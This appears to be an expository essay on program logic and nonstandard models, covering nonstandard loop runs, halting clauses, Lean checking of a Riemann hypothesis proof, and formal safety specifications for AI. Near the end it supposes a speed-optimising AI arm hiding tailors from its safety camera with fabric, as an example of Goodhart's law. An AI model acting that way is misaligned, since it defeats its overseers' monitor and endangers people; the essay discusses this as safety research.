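Step 2 uses a fact about numbers. A final rule lets us take such facts from a first-order theory of the data, such as Peano arithmetic (PA), which has nonstandard models. The loop rule is a kind of induction on the number of passes through the loop. If conditions must be first-order formulas, the rule covers only invariants that such a formula can express.

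### Why the standard reading has no complete proof system

On the standard reading, a program stops only if it does so after finitely many steps, whatever the data are like. Andréka, Németi and Sain (1979), in *Program Verification within and without Logic*, proved that no mechanical proof system captures partial correctness on this reading. Any system that proves nothing incorrect will fail to prove some correct statements, even among those where the program stops on every ordinary input and the output condition is a single equation or similar formula without "and", "or" or quantifiers. This holds for any consistent theory of data with infinitely many provably different terms, such as the numerals.

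The halting problem explains why. For any program q that needs no input, let p be a program that receives a number n, runs q for n steps, and outputs 1 if q has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. On an ordinary number p always stops, and "p outputs 0" is correct exactly when q never stops. If n is nonstandard and q never stops, p runs forever, which counts as partially correct. A proof system of the required kind would therefore let a computer list all the programs that never stop. Since a computer can also list the programs that do stop, by running them, it could decide which programs halt, which is impossible.

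Andréka and colleagues' second theorem shows that some program is correct in the real universe of sets but incorrect in a certain model W of ZFC. This can happen because the standard reading refers to the natural numbers, which can differ between models of ZFC. For example, suppose a program searches for a contradiction in ZFC and its output condition is 0 = 1. If ZFC is consistent, the search never stops, so the program is partially correct. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZFC then has a model in which ZFC is inconsistent. In that model, the search stops after a number of steps that is finite by the model's definition, so the program is incorrect. First-order validity doesn't vary in this way, because a formula that is true in every structure is also valid in W.

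They concluded that "something is wrong with the classical semantics". That seems too strong, since ZFC also leaves some truths of arithmetic unproved, and few people conclude from this that something is wrong with arithmetic. But the theorem shows that the standard reading depends on the reader's notion of "finitely many steps", just as full second-order semantics depends on the notion of "every subset".

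### A loop that stops at a nonstandard tick

The Budapest group instead treated time as Henkin had treated sets. In *A Complete Logic for Reasoning about Programs via Nonstandard Model Theory I*, Andréka, Németi and Sain describe a model consisting of a clock, the data, and a collection of histories, each of which gives a variable's value at every tick. The clock may be any structure that satisfies the chosen axioms for time. They acknowledge that running programs on arbitrary clocks looks counter-intuitive, but reply that anyone with further beliefs about time can add them as axioms.

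Suppose that z is a nonstandard number c, and count one tick for each pass through the copying loop.

| Tick | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | c | 0 |
| 1 | c − 1 | 1 |
| 2 | c − 2 | 2 |
| … | … | … |
| c − 1 | 1 | c − 1 |
| c | 0 | c |

After any finite number of ticks, x is still nonstandard and the loop is still running. But the model also has a nonstandard tick c, at which x is 0 and the program stops with the right answer.

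Németi's *Nonstandard Runs of Floyd-Provable Programs* describes a run of nearly the same program that stops with the wrong answer. The data are the ordinary numbers followed by a single copy of the integers, and the language has symbols for 0, successor and predecessor but not for addition or order. The run agrees with the table at ordinary ticks, but at tick c − n the value of y is c − n + 1. Each step still obeys the program, because y goes up by one. No step connects the ordinary ticks to the nonstandard ones, so the extra 1 doesn't violate the program. The program stops with y = c + 1, although z = c.

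Németi calls a run continuous if it satisfies induction over time, meaning that any first-order property of the variables that is true at tick 0 and passes from each tick to the next is true at every tick. The run with the wrong answer is continuous. A formula in this language can only test whether values lie within some fixed number of steps of one another or of 0. When n is large, x, y, z and 0 are all far apart at ticks n and c − n, so the formula has the same truth value at both. A property that is true at every ordinary tick is therefore also true at ticks early in the nonstandard part, and it passes from those to all the rest.

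So no Hoare proof in this language can show that y = z, even from all the truths about 0, successor and predecessor. The earlier proof relied on the invariant x + y = z, which the language can't express. Németi also points out that adding the order relation to this model makes the run with the right answer discontinuous. The property y < x is true at every ordinary tick and false at every nonstandard tick up to c, but it never changes from true to false in a single step. A nonstandard model of PA has a number about half the size of c, so the property changes at a definite step there, and the run in the table is continuous again.

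Even a program that takes no input can meet its specification only in a nonstandard model. One example is a program that searches for a contradiction in PA, with a specification that consists of PA and the sentence "this program stops". If PA is consistent, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the specification is consistent too, and in every model of it the search stops after a nonstandard number of steps.

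### Completeness over nonstandard time

Hoare's rules become complete once we admit continuous runs in nonstandard models. Németi states that, for any theory T that includes PA, the rules prove a program correct from T exactly when the program is partially correct for every continuous run in every model of T. He and Hajnal Andréka first proved this result. Andréka and Németi's *Abstracts for publications in nonstandard dynamic logic* contrasts it with the incompleteness of the same rules on the standard reading.

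Xu, Sui and Zhang (2017), in *Completeness of Hoare Logic over Nonstandard Models*, describe the runs more simply. Checking that a run is continuous requires checking infinitely many induction axioms. They instead accept a sequence of states as a run of a loop if a single number in the model encodes it in the usual way. Under this definition, the loop "while y < x do y := y + 1", started at y = 0 with x nonstandard, has exactly one run, which ends with y = x, whereas the standard reading gives no result for that input. They prove that, over models of PA, their runs yield the same inputs and outputs as the Budapest group's.

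Nonstandard time makes it harder for a program to be partially correct, because there are more runs to check, but easier for it to stop. Andréka, Németi and Sain (1982), in *A Complete Logic for Reasoning about Programs via Nonstandard Model Theory II*, prove that a simple count-down program stops on every input. They assume induction for the data, some axioms about the order of time, and axioms ensuring that every history a formula describes exists. From 0 the program stops at once. If it stops from a, it also stops from a + 1, because we can add one more pass to the start of the run. By induction it stops from every number. If time is standard, the same axioms about the data don't imply this, since the data may include c, and counting down from c doesn't reach 0 in finitely many steps. A proof of this kind therefore shows that the program stops at some time in the model, but not that it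 stops after finitely many steps.

Using the same framework, Andréka and colleagues found that Floyd's method amounts to assuming induction over ticks of time for formulas that don't quantify over ticks. Axioms for the order of ticks don't let the method prove anything more, but axioms for adding ticks together do. With addition, we can reason that if a program runs the same computation twice, the second run repeats the first a fixed number of ticks later. This extra strength matters only when the theory of the data is weak. If that theory includes PA, even full induction over time proves no more than Floyd's method.

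### Hoare's rules as the definition of a language

So far we have used Hoare logic to prove things about programs whose behaviour we already understood. Some computer scientists also use it to define a programming language, giving the meaning of a program by its triples instead of by a description of how it runs. In *Nonstandard Axiomatic Semantics* (2026), Cousot argues that such a definition doesn't determine how programs execute. Cousot lets the conditions P and Q be any sets of states, whether or not a formula defines them, so the problem isn't caused by a weak language for stating conditions.

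The definition leaves room for three kinds of nonstandard execution of a loop:

- executions that start and never stop, but continue past every finite step into one or more copies of the integers
- executions that stop but never started, because every step has another before it
- executions that neither start nor stop.

The loop "while x < 0 do x := x + 1" is an example of the second kind. Ordinarily x begins at some −n and increases to 0. In the extra execution, x takes the values …, −3, −2, −1, 0, with no first state, and the invariant x ≤ 0 is true throughout.

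Cousot proves that including these executions doesn't change which triples are valid. Those that never stop can't violate a triple, since triples only restrict the states in which programs stop. An execution that never started has no initial state for P to describe, so Cousot requires only that if P is true at some point in its last, ordinary stretch, Q is true at the end. The execution from that point on is an ordinary finite run, which the triple already covers.

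The list doesn't include runs like the one in the table, which start at tick 0 and stop at tick c. If conditions can be arbitrary sets, the loop rule excludes such runs. Let I be the set of states that the loop reaches from its starting state in finitely many passes. Every pass that starts in I ends in I, so I is an invariant. If the loop never stops in the ordinary sense, x ≠ 0 in every state in I, so I ∧ ¬B is empty and the rule implies that the loop never stops, even at a tick like c. Dedekind's theorem uses induction in the same way, and both arguments require "any set" to cover all sets. The rule still doesn't exclude Cousot's executions, because a triple relates the beginning of an execution to its end, and each of Cousot's lacks at least one of these.

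Requiring the strongest possible invariant does not always exclude nonstandard ticks. The requirement resembles the definition of the natural numbers as the smallest set containing 0 and closed under successor. Cousot proposed it in a shorter draft, *Non Standard Axiomatic Semantics*, but admitted that Hoare logic can't express it. The longer paper rejects the proposal. The program "x := 0; while true do skip", in which "skip" does nothing, has the strongest invariant x = 0, which holds at nonstandard ticks as well as ordinary ones.

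An additional proof obligation restores uniqueness. It uses the ordinals, which continue the counting numbers into the infinite but contain no endless descending sequence. The first infinite ordinal is ω. An execution that starts must have a counter that begins at 0, goes up by one with each pass, and stays below ω. An execution that contains a copy of the integers has no such counter, because the values would descend for ever as we went back through that copy. An execution that stops must have a second counter that gives the number of passes remaining, with a bound below ω, which excludes executions without a start. Ordinary executions of deterministic programs satisfy both conditions, so existing proofs don't have to change. Alternatively, a language can be defined to have only the standard executions, as the specification language Event-B is.

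Cousot writes that nonstandard models of computation "were never considered", which overlooks the work in Budapest. That work also shows that the counters exclude the extra executions only for readers who already agree on what ω is, because "below ω" includes nonstandard numbers in the model W.

### No junk and no confusion

In algebraic specification, computer scientists specify a data type, such as lists or numbers, by naming some operations and writing axioms about them. Under loose semantics, every structure that satisfies the axioms is an acceptable interpretation. In the lecture slides *Loose Specifications*, Schreiner sorts the unwanted interpretations into those with confusion, where different terms have the same value, and those with junk, meaning values that no term denotes.

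Consider two axioms for addition:

- n + 0 = n
- n + Succ(m) = Succ(n + m)

A structure with a single object satisfies both, since every term then denotes that object. This is confusion. If the logic has "not" and "if … then", axioms can exclude it by stating that 0 is not a successor and that different numbers have different successors. Junk is harder to exclude. For a type with two values, the axiom "b = True ∨ b = False" is enough. But as Schreiner notes, no first-order axioms can exclude junk from a type with infinitely many values. The nonstandard number c is an example of such junk.

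Initial semantics excludes both by interpreting the same two axioms differently. We form every term that contains no variables, such as 0, Succ(0) and 0 + Succ(0), and group together the terms that can be proved equal from the axioms. These groups are the elements of the intended structure. There is no junk, because every element comes from a term, and no confusion, because terms share an element only if they can be proved equal. Using the axioms, we can reduce every term to 0 with some number of Succs in front, so the groups correspond to 0, 1, 2 and so on. 0 and Succ(0) are different elements because they cannot be proved equal, even though 0 ≠ Succ(0) is not an axiom.

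The text is the same under both semantics, so the specification language determines which one applies. Sannella and Wirsing, in *Specification Languages*, describe such a language as a "commitment" to a compatible set of choices. ACT ONE uses initial semantics, which restricts axioms to equations, with or without equations as conditions. It also means that every specification has a model, though it may be trivial. If an author mistakenly adds the axiom Succ(0) = 0, no contradiction results, but all the numbers are equal in the resulting model.

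Other languages keep loose semantics but let the author restrict particular types. In the notation that Schreiner teaches, the keyword "generated" allows only structures in which every value of the type comes from a term built with chosen operations, called constructors. "Freely generated" requires exactly one such term for each value. With 0 and Succ as constructors, any two structures that satisfy the number axioms are isomorphic, because we can match each constructor term's value in one with its value in the other.

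This method suits the shutdown rule. Its author could declare that 0 and S freely generate the times, which would remove c. The author could also leave Off loose, so that the machine may stop at any tick that has a numeral. However, the method can't specify the real numbers, since there are uncountably many of them and only countably many terms. It also fixes structures only up to isomorphism, so it doesn't solve the problem with machine B.

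### Whether the convention is just more theory

The keyword "generated" in the file determines which structures are candidates before anyone checks the axioms. Unlike an axiom, it isn't a sentence that is true or false in a structure. Sannella and Wirsing point out that higher-order logic, which has quantifiers over sets, can express the same restriction as an ordinary formula, but lacks a complete proof system. For numbers, that formula is the induction axiom of PA2. A reader can interpret it as Henkin does, so that its set quantifier may range over only some of the sets of numbers. The keyword has no set quantifiers, so it can't be reinterpreted in this way.

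The language's manual has to explain the keyword in further sentences. It states that every value comes from a term, and that a term is a finite string of symbols. A reader who counts c as finite will accept c Succs followed by a 0 as a term with the value c. Someone working inside the model W would construct the initial structure for the two axioms correctly and still obtain nonstandard numbers. So Putnam's objection applies to the convention as the manual states it.

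But the convention requires the reader to understand only the notion of a finite string, which she already uses to recognise the formulas in the file. This is no more than the quantifier "finitely many" requires, and far less than "every subset" requires.

In practice, the keyword "generated" allows proofs by induction on how a term is built. A first-order proof tool applies this induction to one formula at a time, as PA does, so the proofs people write with it don't show which reading of the keyword they have in mind.

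## Which clauses unintended models can and cannot affect

Many users of a specification never need to know which reading of it is intended, because its theorems are true on every reading that makes its axioms true. Unintended models cause serious problems only for some kinds of clause, and a clause's form shows whether it is one of them.

### What a proof guarantees

The rules of first-order logic are sound, meaning they never lead from premises true in a structure to a conclusion false in it. A theorem is therefore true in every model of its axioms, including the intended structure if the axioms are true there. Suppose an engineer proves, from true axioms about a machine, that it is off at some tick after the button press. Then the machine stops after finitely many ticks. The axioms also have nonstandard models, but these can't make the theorem false of the real machine.

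Unintended models limit what anyone can prove. If a sentence is false in even one model of the axioms, there is no proof of it from those axioms. Németi's run with the wrong answer ruled out a proof about a correct copying program in this way.

Unintended models also matter when people settle for less than a proof. Suppose a tool reports that a machine's description is consistent with the shutdown rule. Some model then makes both true, but perhaps only a model in which the machine stops at the nonstandard tick c. The report is therefore much weaker than a proof that the machine meets the rule.

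The guarantee from soundness also requires the axioms to be true. People often have better evidence that a theory is consistent than that it is true, but for some clauses consistency is enough.

### Clauses with a deadline

Consider the clause "off within 100 steps":

∃t (0 < t ∧ t ≤ 100 ∧ Off(t))

Because nonstandard ticks come after all the ordinary ones, the clause is equivalent to "off at 1, or off at 2, …, or off at 100" in every model of PA.

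If a program controls the machine, PA can also calculate the program's first 100 steps. PA then either proves or refutes the clause, so the clause has the same truth value in every model. If a person controls the switch, the machine can be off at different times in different models, but the clause concerns the same 100 ticks in all of them.

The deadline has to be a numeral or an expression that evaluates to one. "Off within d steps, where d is a number to be agreed later" doesn't rule out a nonstandard stopping time, because until the specification fixes d, it has models in which d is nonstandard and the machine stops only at c. A huge deadline such as 10¹⁰⁰ does rule this out, though nobody could run the check.

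### "Never" and "eventually"

Many requirements have no deadline. "This program never sends the signal" is a Π1 sentence, meaning that every number n passes some mechanical check, in this case that the program sends no signal at step n. "This program eventually halts" is a Σ1 sentence, meaning that some number passes such a check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* defines Σ1 sentences by their form, which is "there is" followed by a formula whose quantifiers all have bounds, such as "for all x < t".

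If a consistent theory containing basic arithmetic proves a Π1 sentence, that sentence is true of the ordinary numbers. The argument is short.

1. Suppose the theory proves that every number passes the check, but some ordinary number, say 7, fails it.
2. Running the check on 7 is a finite calculation, and basic arithmetic can reproduce it. So the theory proves that 7 fails.
3. The theory also proves that 7 passes, because it proves that every number does. It is therefore inconsistent.

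This argument does not require the theory's axioms to be true. The conclusion would follow even if every model of the theory contained nonstandard numbers, because each model begins with the ordinary numbers and gives the right result for each of them.

For Σ1 sentences the situation is reversed. If a program halts, for example at step 5,000, basic arithmetic can prove it by working through the steps. But a consistent theory may prove that a program halts when it doesn't, since the step at which it halts may be a nonstandard number in every model of the theory. To rule this out we need 1-consistency, the stronger assumption that the theory proves no false Σ1 sentence.

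The table applies to clauses about what a program does. "Basic arithmetic" means Robinson's Q, a weak theory of arithmetic without induction. The last column assumes that the theory contains Q.

| Clause | If it is true, can basic arithmetic prove it? | If a consistent theory proves it, is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| Halts within 100 steps | Yes | Yes |
| Never halts (Π1) | Not always | Yes |
| Halts eventually (Σ1) | Yes | Not always |
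| Halts on every input | Not always | Not always |

The last row covers a very common requirement on programs, and 1-consistency is enough for it too. A theory that proves "for every input there is a step at which the program halts" also proves the Σ1 sentence for each particular input. If the theory is 1-consistent, all of those sentences are true, and so is the general claim.

We can calculate what a program does at step 7 with basic arithmetic, but not whether a physical fuse blows at tick 7. A consistent theory with a false axiom about fuses could therefore prove that a fuse never blows, even if it does. Observation can expose this mistake, because adding the true report "the fuse blew at tick 7" makes the theory inconsistent. No such report could refute a false theorem that a fuse will blow eventually, because at every tick the fuse might still blow later.

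### A consistent theory that is wrong about halting

Suppose a machine's controller checks every proof in PA, one per tick, and switches the machine off if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. If PA is consistent, as almost everyone believes, the machine runs forever. Suppose we now add the sentence "PA is inconsistent" to PA.

1. The enlarged theory is consistent. If the new sentence contradicted PA, PA would prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it can't do if it is consistent.
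2. The new sentence means that some number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. The controller tries every proof in turn, so the enlarged theory proves that the machine switches off.

A supplier could deliver this proof, and a proof checker that allowed the extra axiom would accept it. The machine never stops, even though every step of the proof is correct and the theory is consistent.

For each numeral n, the enlarged theory also proves, by calculation, that the machine is still on at tick n. This doesn't produce a contradiction, because in each model of the theory the controller finds its "proof" at a nonstandard tick. The theory even proves its own inconsistency, since it proves that PA is inconsistent and it contains PA. All its theorems of the form "this program never halts" are nevertheless true, by the argument about Π1 sentences.

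A buyer can guard against such a proof by stating in the contract which axioms the supplier may use, or by requiring a bound on when the machine will stop. If the supplier has to prove "off within n ticks" for a particular n, no consistent theory containing basic arithmetic can prove it, because the statement is false and basic arithmetic can refute it by computing the first n ticks. But this is a stricter requirement, and some programs that do halt take so long that nobody can name a useful bound.

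Choosing axioms again raises the question of why we should trust what they prove about halting. For PA, the usual answer is that its axioms are true of the ordinary numbers, so its theorems are too. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* calls this assumption the soundness of PA, and distinguishes a version of Gödel's first theorem that relies on it from the standard version, which needs only consistency. David Hilbert had hoped to justify theories of arithmetic without appealing to truth. His school planned to replace each "there is" in a proof with a term for a particular example, and then replace the terms with numerals. In *The Collapse of the Hilbert Program*, Kripke (2021) points out that success would have established 1-consistency as well as consistency, and shows that a theory can't prove that the method always works for its own proofs.

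If nobody has found a contradiction in a theory after long use, that gives some reason to believe its theorems that a program never halts, but much less reason to believe its theorems that a program eventually halts. A contradiction has a finite proof, so if the theory is inconsistent, a search will eventually find one. But if a consistent theory wrongly proves that a program halts, the program runs forever, and no amount of watching it will reveal the mistake.

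### The Riemann hypothesis as a "never" clause

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function ζ(s), which is the sum of 1/nˢ over all positive whole numbers n when s is a complex number with real part greater than 1. Mathematicians extend the function to every other complex number except s = 1. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. This doesn't look like a claim about mechanical checks, because there are uncountably many complex numbers and no program could test them one by one.

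The hypothesis is nevertheless equivalent to a Π1 sentence. Lagarias, in *An Elementary Problem Equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis*, gave one that uses little beyond school mathematics. Let σ(n) be the sum of the divisors of n, and let Hₙ be 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when, for every n ≥ 1,

σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + e^(Hₙ) ln(Hₙ)

For n = 12, the divisors 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 add up to 28, and the right-hand side is about 28.32, so the inequality holds narrowly.

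A computer can only approximate the right-hand side, which involves logarithms and powers of e. But if σ(n) were larger for some n, enough decimal places would show it. A program that tried every n at every level of precision would therefore find a counterexample if there were one. An older criterion avoids approximation altogether. Davis (2017), in *Riemann Hypothesis as Pi-0-1 arithmetic proposition*, recalls the version he published in 1976 with Yuri Matiyasevich and Julia Robinson:

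(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/δ(n) − n²/2)² < 36n³, for every n ≥ 1

*On the Riemann Hypothesis and Hilbert's Tenth Problem* (Nayebi, 2023) gives the full proof. The function δ is computable. For instance, δ(4) is 1 · 2 · 6 = 12, the product of the least common multiples of the numbers up to 1, up to 2 and up to 3. Both sides are fractions, so each check is exact, but the number of terms soon becomes enormous. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016) uses this criterion to build a Turing machine with 5,372 states that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false.

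On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the hypothesis. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Lean's logic is much stronger than PA, and its axioms have nonstandard models if they have any models. The proof doesn't depend on excluding those models.

1. Lagarias's argument is ordinary mathematics that Lean's logic can express. Since that logic proves the Riemann hypothesis, it also proves that the inequality holds for every n.
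2. If the inequality failed for some ordinary n, Lean's logic could prove that too, by calculation, and would be inconsistent.
3. So if Lean's logic is consistent, the inequality holds for every ordinary n, and by Lagarias's theorem the Riemann hypothesis is true.

Someone who doubts that Lean's axioms describe anything real can therefore still accept the result, provided she believes the axioms are consistent and accepts Lagarias's theorem. Consistency alone would not be enough for the claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, because that claim says that for every n there is such a pair above n, which has the same form as "halts on every input".

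The proof doesn't by itself settle whether PA can prove the inequality. If PA can't, some nonstandard model of PA contains a nonstandard n that violates it. Such an n would have no bearing on the zeros of the zeta function or on the ordinary primes.

### How the communities checked the proof

For all this to apply, the computer must have checked a real proof of the right sentence. Xena, a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, had published four tests for such claims a week earlier, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that Alpöge's proof passes all four. (Mathlib is the library of definitions and theorems that Lean users share.)

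Three of the tests are mechanical. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof. Two independent programs checked that the theorem it proves matches Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the whole proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, one of which is a form of the axiom of choice, so no one had added an axiom such as "PA is inconsistent".

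A checker could have a bug that makes it accept a faulty proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports that AI models became very good at finding such bugs during 2026, and that several turned up in Lean's own checker and in others. In response, Breitner wrote con-leche, a checker with a proof, relative to set theory, that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. In particular, con-leche never accepts a file as a proof of 0 = 1. That is a "never" clause about a program, so it is true as long as the set theory used in the proof is consistent, and deviant models of set theory don't affect it either.

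The remaining test is whether Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis means what mathematicians mean by it. In words, the statement is that for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. Experts in Lean and in number theory read the statement and the definitions it uses, and judged them correct.

The condition s ≠ 1 shows the kind of detail they have to look for. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean has a value everywhere, so Mathlib has to assign an arbitrary one there. If that value were 0, then 1 would count as a zero with the wrong real part, and without the condition the statement would be false for a reason unrelated to Riemann's conjecture.

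A single value can also make a statement on paper false. The survey *The Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) states Lagarias's inequality for every n ≥ 1 with < instead of ≤. Both sides equal 1 when n = 1, so that version is false whether or not the Riemann hypothesis is true.

### Why reading the statement is not a proof

A proof derives formal sentences from other formal sentences. What mathematicians mean by "the Riemann hypothesis" is not a formal sentence, so no proof can conclude that Mathlib's statement expresses it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* likewise says that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement someone intended.

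Further proofs can still provide evidence that a formal statement says what was intended. Someone could prove in Lean that Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to Lagarias's inequality, which is easier to read because it involves divisors and fractions instead of complex functions. Experts would still have to judge whether the formal inequality is the right one. Proving familiar facts about a definition also helps, since a wrong definition of the zeta function would probably lack the properties that number theorists expect.

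This partly resembles Putnam's objection, since each added theorem is one more formal text for someone to read. But the mistakes that reviewers look for don't come from deviant models. In Xena's example, a line of Lean appears to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The variables range over Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The line is therefore false of the ordinary numbers under the interpretation that Lean's users intend, so a categorical theory of arithmetic would not prevent the mistake.

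A false statement of this kind can't have a proof if Lean's logic is consistent. A statement weaker than intended is more dangerous, because it may have a valid proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, of which 290 came with Lean code. Xena counted around 38 of those 290 whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and noted that OpenAI never claimed it did. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. A reader who knew only that a computer had checked the code could easily think it had checked a proof of the whole conjecture.

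The experts' task was fairly easy for the Riemann hypothesis, which takes one line to state once a well-tested library has defined the zeta function. It is much harder for the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena reports no one yet who claims to have checked them carefully. According to Xena, the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's code proves the theorem. If one of the groups on the list were defined wrongly, the classification would probably be false, so it could not be proved. The proof is therefore good evidence against mistakes that make the statement false, but not against mistakes that make it easier to prove.

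## Adding clauses about people and harm to a specification for an AI system

Experts could check the Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis because mathematicians agree on what the zeta function is. Some AI safety researchers want proofs of the same quality about AI systems that act in the world. The statements to be proved would contain words such as "person" and "harm", which have no agreed definition.

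### Proofs about the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. Because it is a description, it is closer to what logicians call a theory than to what they call a model. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model, or puts a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

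Without a world model, one can only verify statements about a system's inputs and outputs. Whether a chatbot's advice harms anyone depends on what happens after someone follows it.

The designs allow for the possibility that the world model is wrong. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is about 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million and n is 1,000. But this calculation covers only mistakes about what will happen. If "harm" in the specification refers to something other than harm, the system may satisfy the specification at every step and still hurt people.

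Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications on a scale from 0 to 7. At level 3, people write specifications by hand for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise. At level 4, the specification is a logical formula, but neural networks learn which physical states some of its words apply to. A level 7 specification would cover everything that people might want in every context. Dalrymple and colleagues call "harm" a vague predicate because people sometimes disagree about whether anyone was harmed.

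ARIA, a British public research funder, runs a programme called Safeguarded AI along these lines, which Dalrymple directed until 2026. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that it had dropped a plan to develop specialised AI systems for the work because general-purpose models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that by May 2026 the programme had moved £18 million from that plan into modelling and verification tools, and had chosen cybersecurity as its first application. Ammann adds that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, people's trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them.

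Dalrymple has lowered his expectations of the approach. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, he described the programme's work on world models as still mostly theoretical. He thought guarantees were possible for narrow uses, where people can reliably audit the specification's account of what counts as a hazard.

### More axioms about persons and harm

Consider a robot arm in a clothing workshop that contains both tailors and mannequins. Its specification includes the clause "no person is harmed":

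∀x ∀t (Person(x) → ¬Harmed(x, t))

Here x ranges over the things in the workshop and t over ticks of a clock. This is a "never" clause, but no program can calculate whether someone is harmed, so it lacks the guarantee that Π1 sentences have.

On its own, the clause is easy to satisfy. It is true in any model where "Person" applies to nothing, where "Harmed" applies to nothing, or where "Person" stands for the mannequins and nothing damages them.

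Suppose we add three axioms:

- The workshop contains at least one person.
- Every person is alive, and no mannequin is.
- If the arm hits a person with a force of more than 150 newtons, that person is harmed.

The first axiom excludes the model without persons. The third excludes the model without harm, if the arm hits someone that hard. The second excludes the mannequins only if "alive" keeps its usual meaning, and a reader can reinterpret that word too. For example, "person" could stand for mannequins, "mannequin" for tailors, "alive" for stuffed, and "harmed" for torn. If the arm never touches a mannequin but breaks a tailor's wrist, the clause and all three axioms are true under this reading. Further axioms would require reinterpreting more words, but the permutation argument shows that this is always possible.

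The axioms also leave open every case they don't mention. Suppose fumes from the glue slowly damage a tailor's lungs. This is harm in some models but not in others. We could close the gap by adding an axiom that a person is harmed *exactly when* the arm hits them with more than 150 newtons. That axiom excludes far more models, but it is false of the real workshop, because fumes harm people too. An engineer could then correctly prove from the axioms that nobody is harmed while the tailors are getting ill.

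Each axiom we add to exclude a deviant model may also exclude the intended one. This risk hardly arose for the shutdown rule, which uses familiar arithmetic, but it is hard to avoid with a vague word like "harm". A proof protects the tailors only if the axioms are true when "person" and "harmed" have their ordinary meanings. The axioms can't settle whether they are, so people have to judge by looking at workshops and tailors.

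### A richer logic

Suppose the writers decide that injuries which heal don't count as harm:

∀x ∀t (Harmed(x, t) ↔ (Injured(x, t) ∧ ¬∃u (u > t ∧ Healthy(x, u))))

If time obeys only first-order axioms, this definition has the same problem as the shutdown rule. In one model, the arm injures a tailor at tick 5 and he is healthy again from the nonstandard tick c onward. He counts as unharmed, although nobody watching him would ever see him recover. Second-order induction under full semantics excludes this model, and so does the quantifier "finitely many". A deadline works just as well, because people live for a limited time. The writers can replace "never recovers" with "does not recover within 150 years" and stay in first-order logic.

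A richer logic can't define "person" by itself. If a formula containing only logical symbols is true of a tailor, it is also true of a mannequin, because we can swap the two without changing anything the formula describes. This holds even if the formula quantifies over every set of objects. A purely logical formula with one free variable therefore applies to every object in the domain or to none. To separate people from other objects, the formula needs a non-logical word such as "alive", and readers can reinterpret that word as before.

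For this specification, then, a richer logic brings little in return for the grasp of "finitely many" or "every subset" that its readers need.

### A grounding axiom

The writers might instead connect the word "person" to an instrument, such as a camera above the workbench with software that labels whatever is in view. They would then add the axiom that something is a person exactly when it causes the camera system to output "person".

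As with machine A, the wire from the camera to the arm's controller makes the controller respond to this workshop and not to another building. The sentence can't do this, because it excludes only models in which "person" does not match the camera's reports.

However, the camera labels a mannequin in a coat as a person and misses a tailor behind a curtain. The writers could define "person" as whatever the camera labels as a person. The axiom would then be true by definition, but the arm could hit the tailor without violating the clause. If they keep the word's ordinary meaning, the axiom is false, and a proof that uses it guarantees nothing about the tailor.

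A weaker axiom might be true, for example that the camera misses a person within the arm's reach at most once in a million times. Engineers can test this, and the designs Dalrymple and colleagues describe can use such probabilities. But the tests cover only the conditions in which the engineers ran them, and the AI system may change those conditions. If the arm can work faster whenever the camera sees nobody, a system that optimises for speed may learn to hang fabric between the camera and the tailors. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this danger as Goodhart's law: a measure that tracks something well in normal situations may stop tracking it once a system optimises for the measure.

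Finding a sensor for harm is harder still. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a definition may have to mention things that nobody observes, such as how a group of wise people would judge an outcome. Ammann suggests limiting the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what would have happened if the system had done nothing. No instrument measures either directly. Quigley and Maynard, whose audit compares a system's use of words with a declared standard, treat reference to objects and social norms as different kinds of meaning, and they find measurement less settled for social norms. A system may pass an audit of one kind and fail an audit of the other, and the word "harm" seems to need both kinds of meaning.

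| Addition | Removes | Leaves | Relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| More axioms | Models that break a stated connection, such as a workshop without persons | Mannequins as "persons", with other words changed to match; cases the axioms don't mention | People's judgement that the axioms are true |
| A richer logic | Recovery at a tick that nobody could reach by counting | Wrong objects and unmentioned cases | A grasp of "finitely many" or "every subset" |
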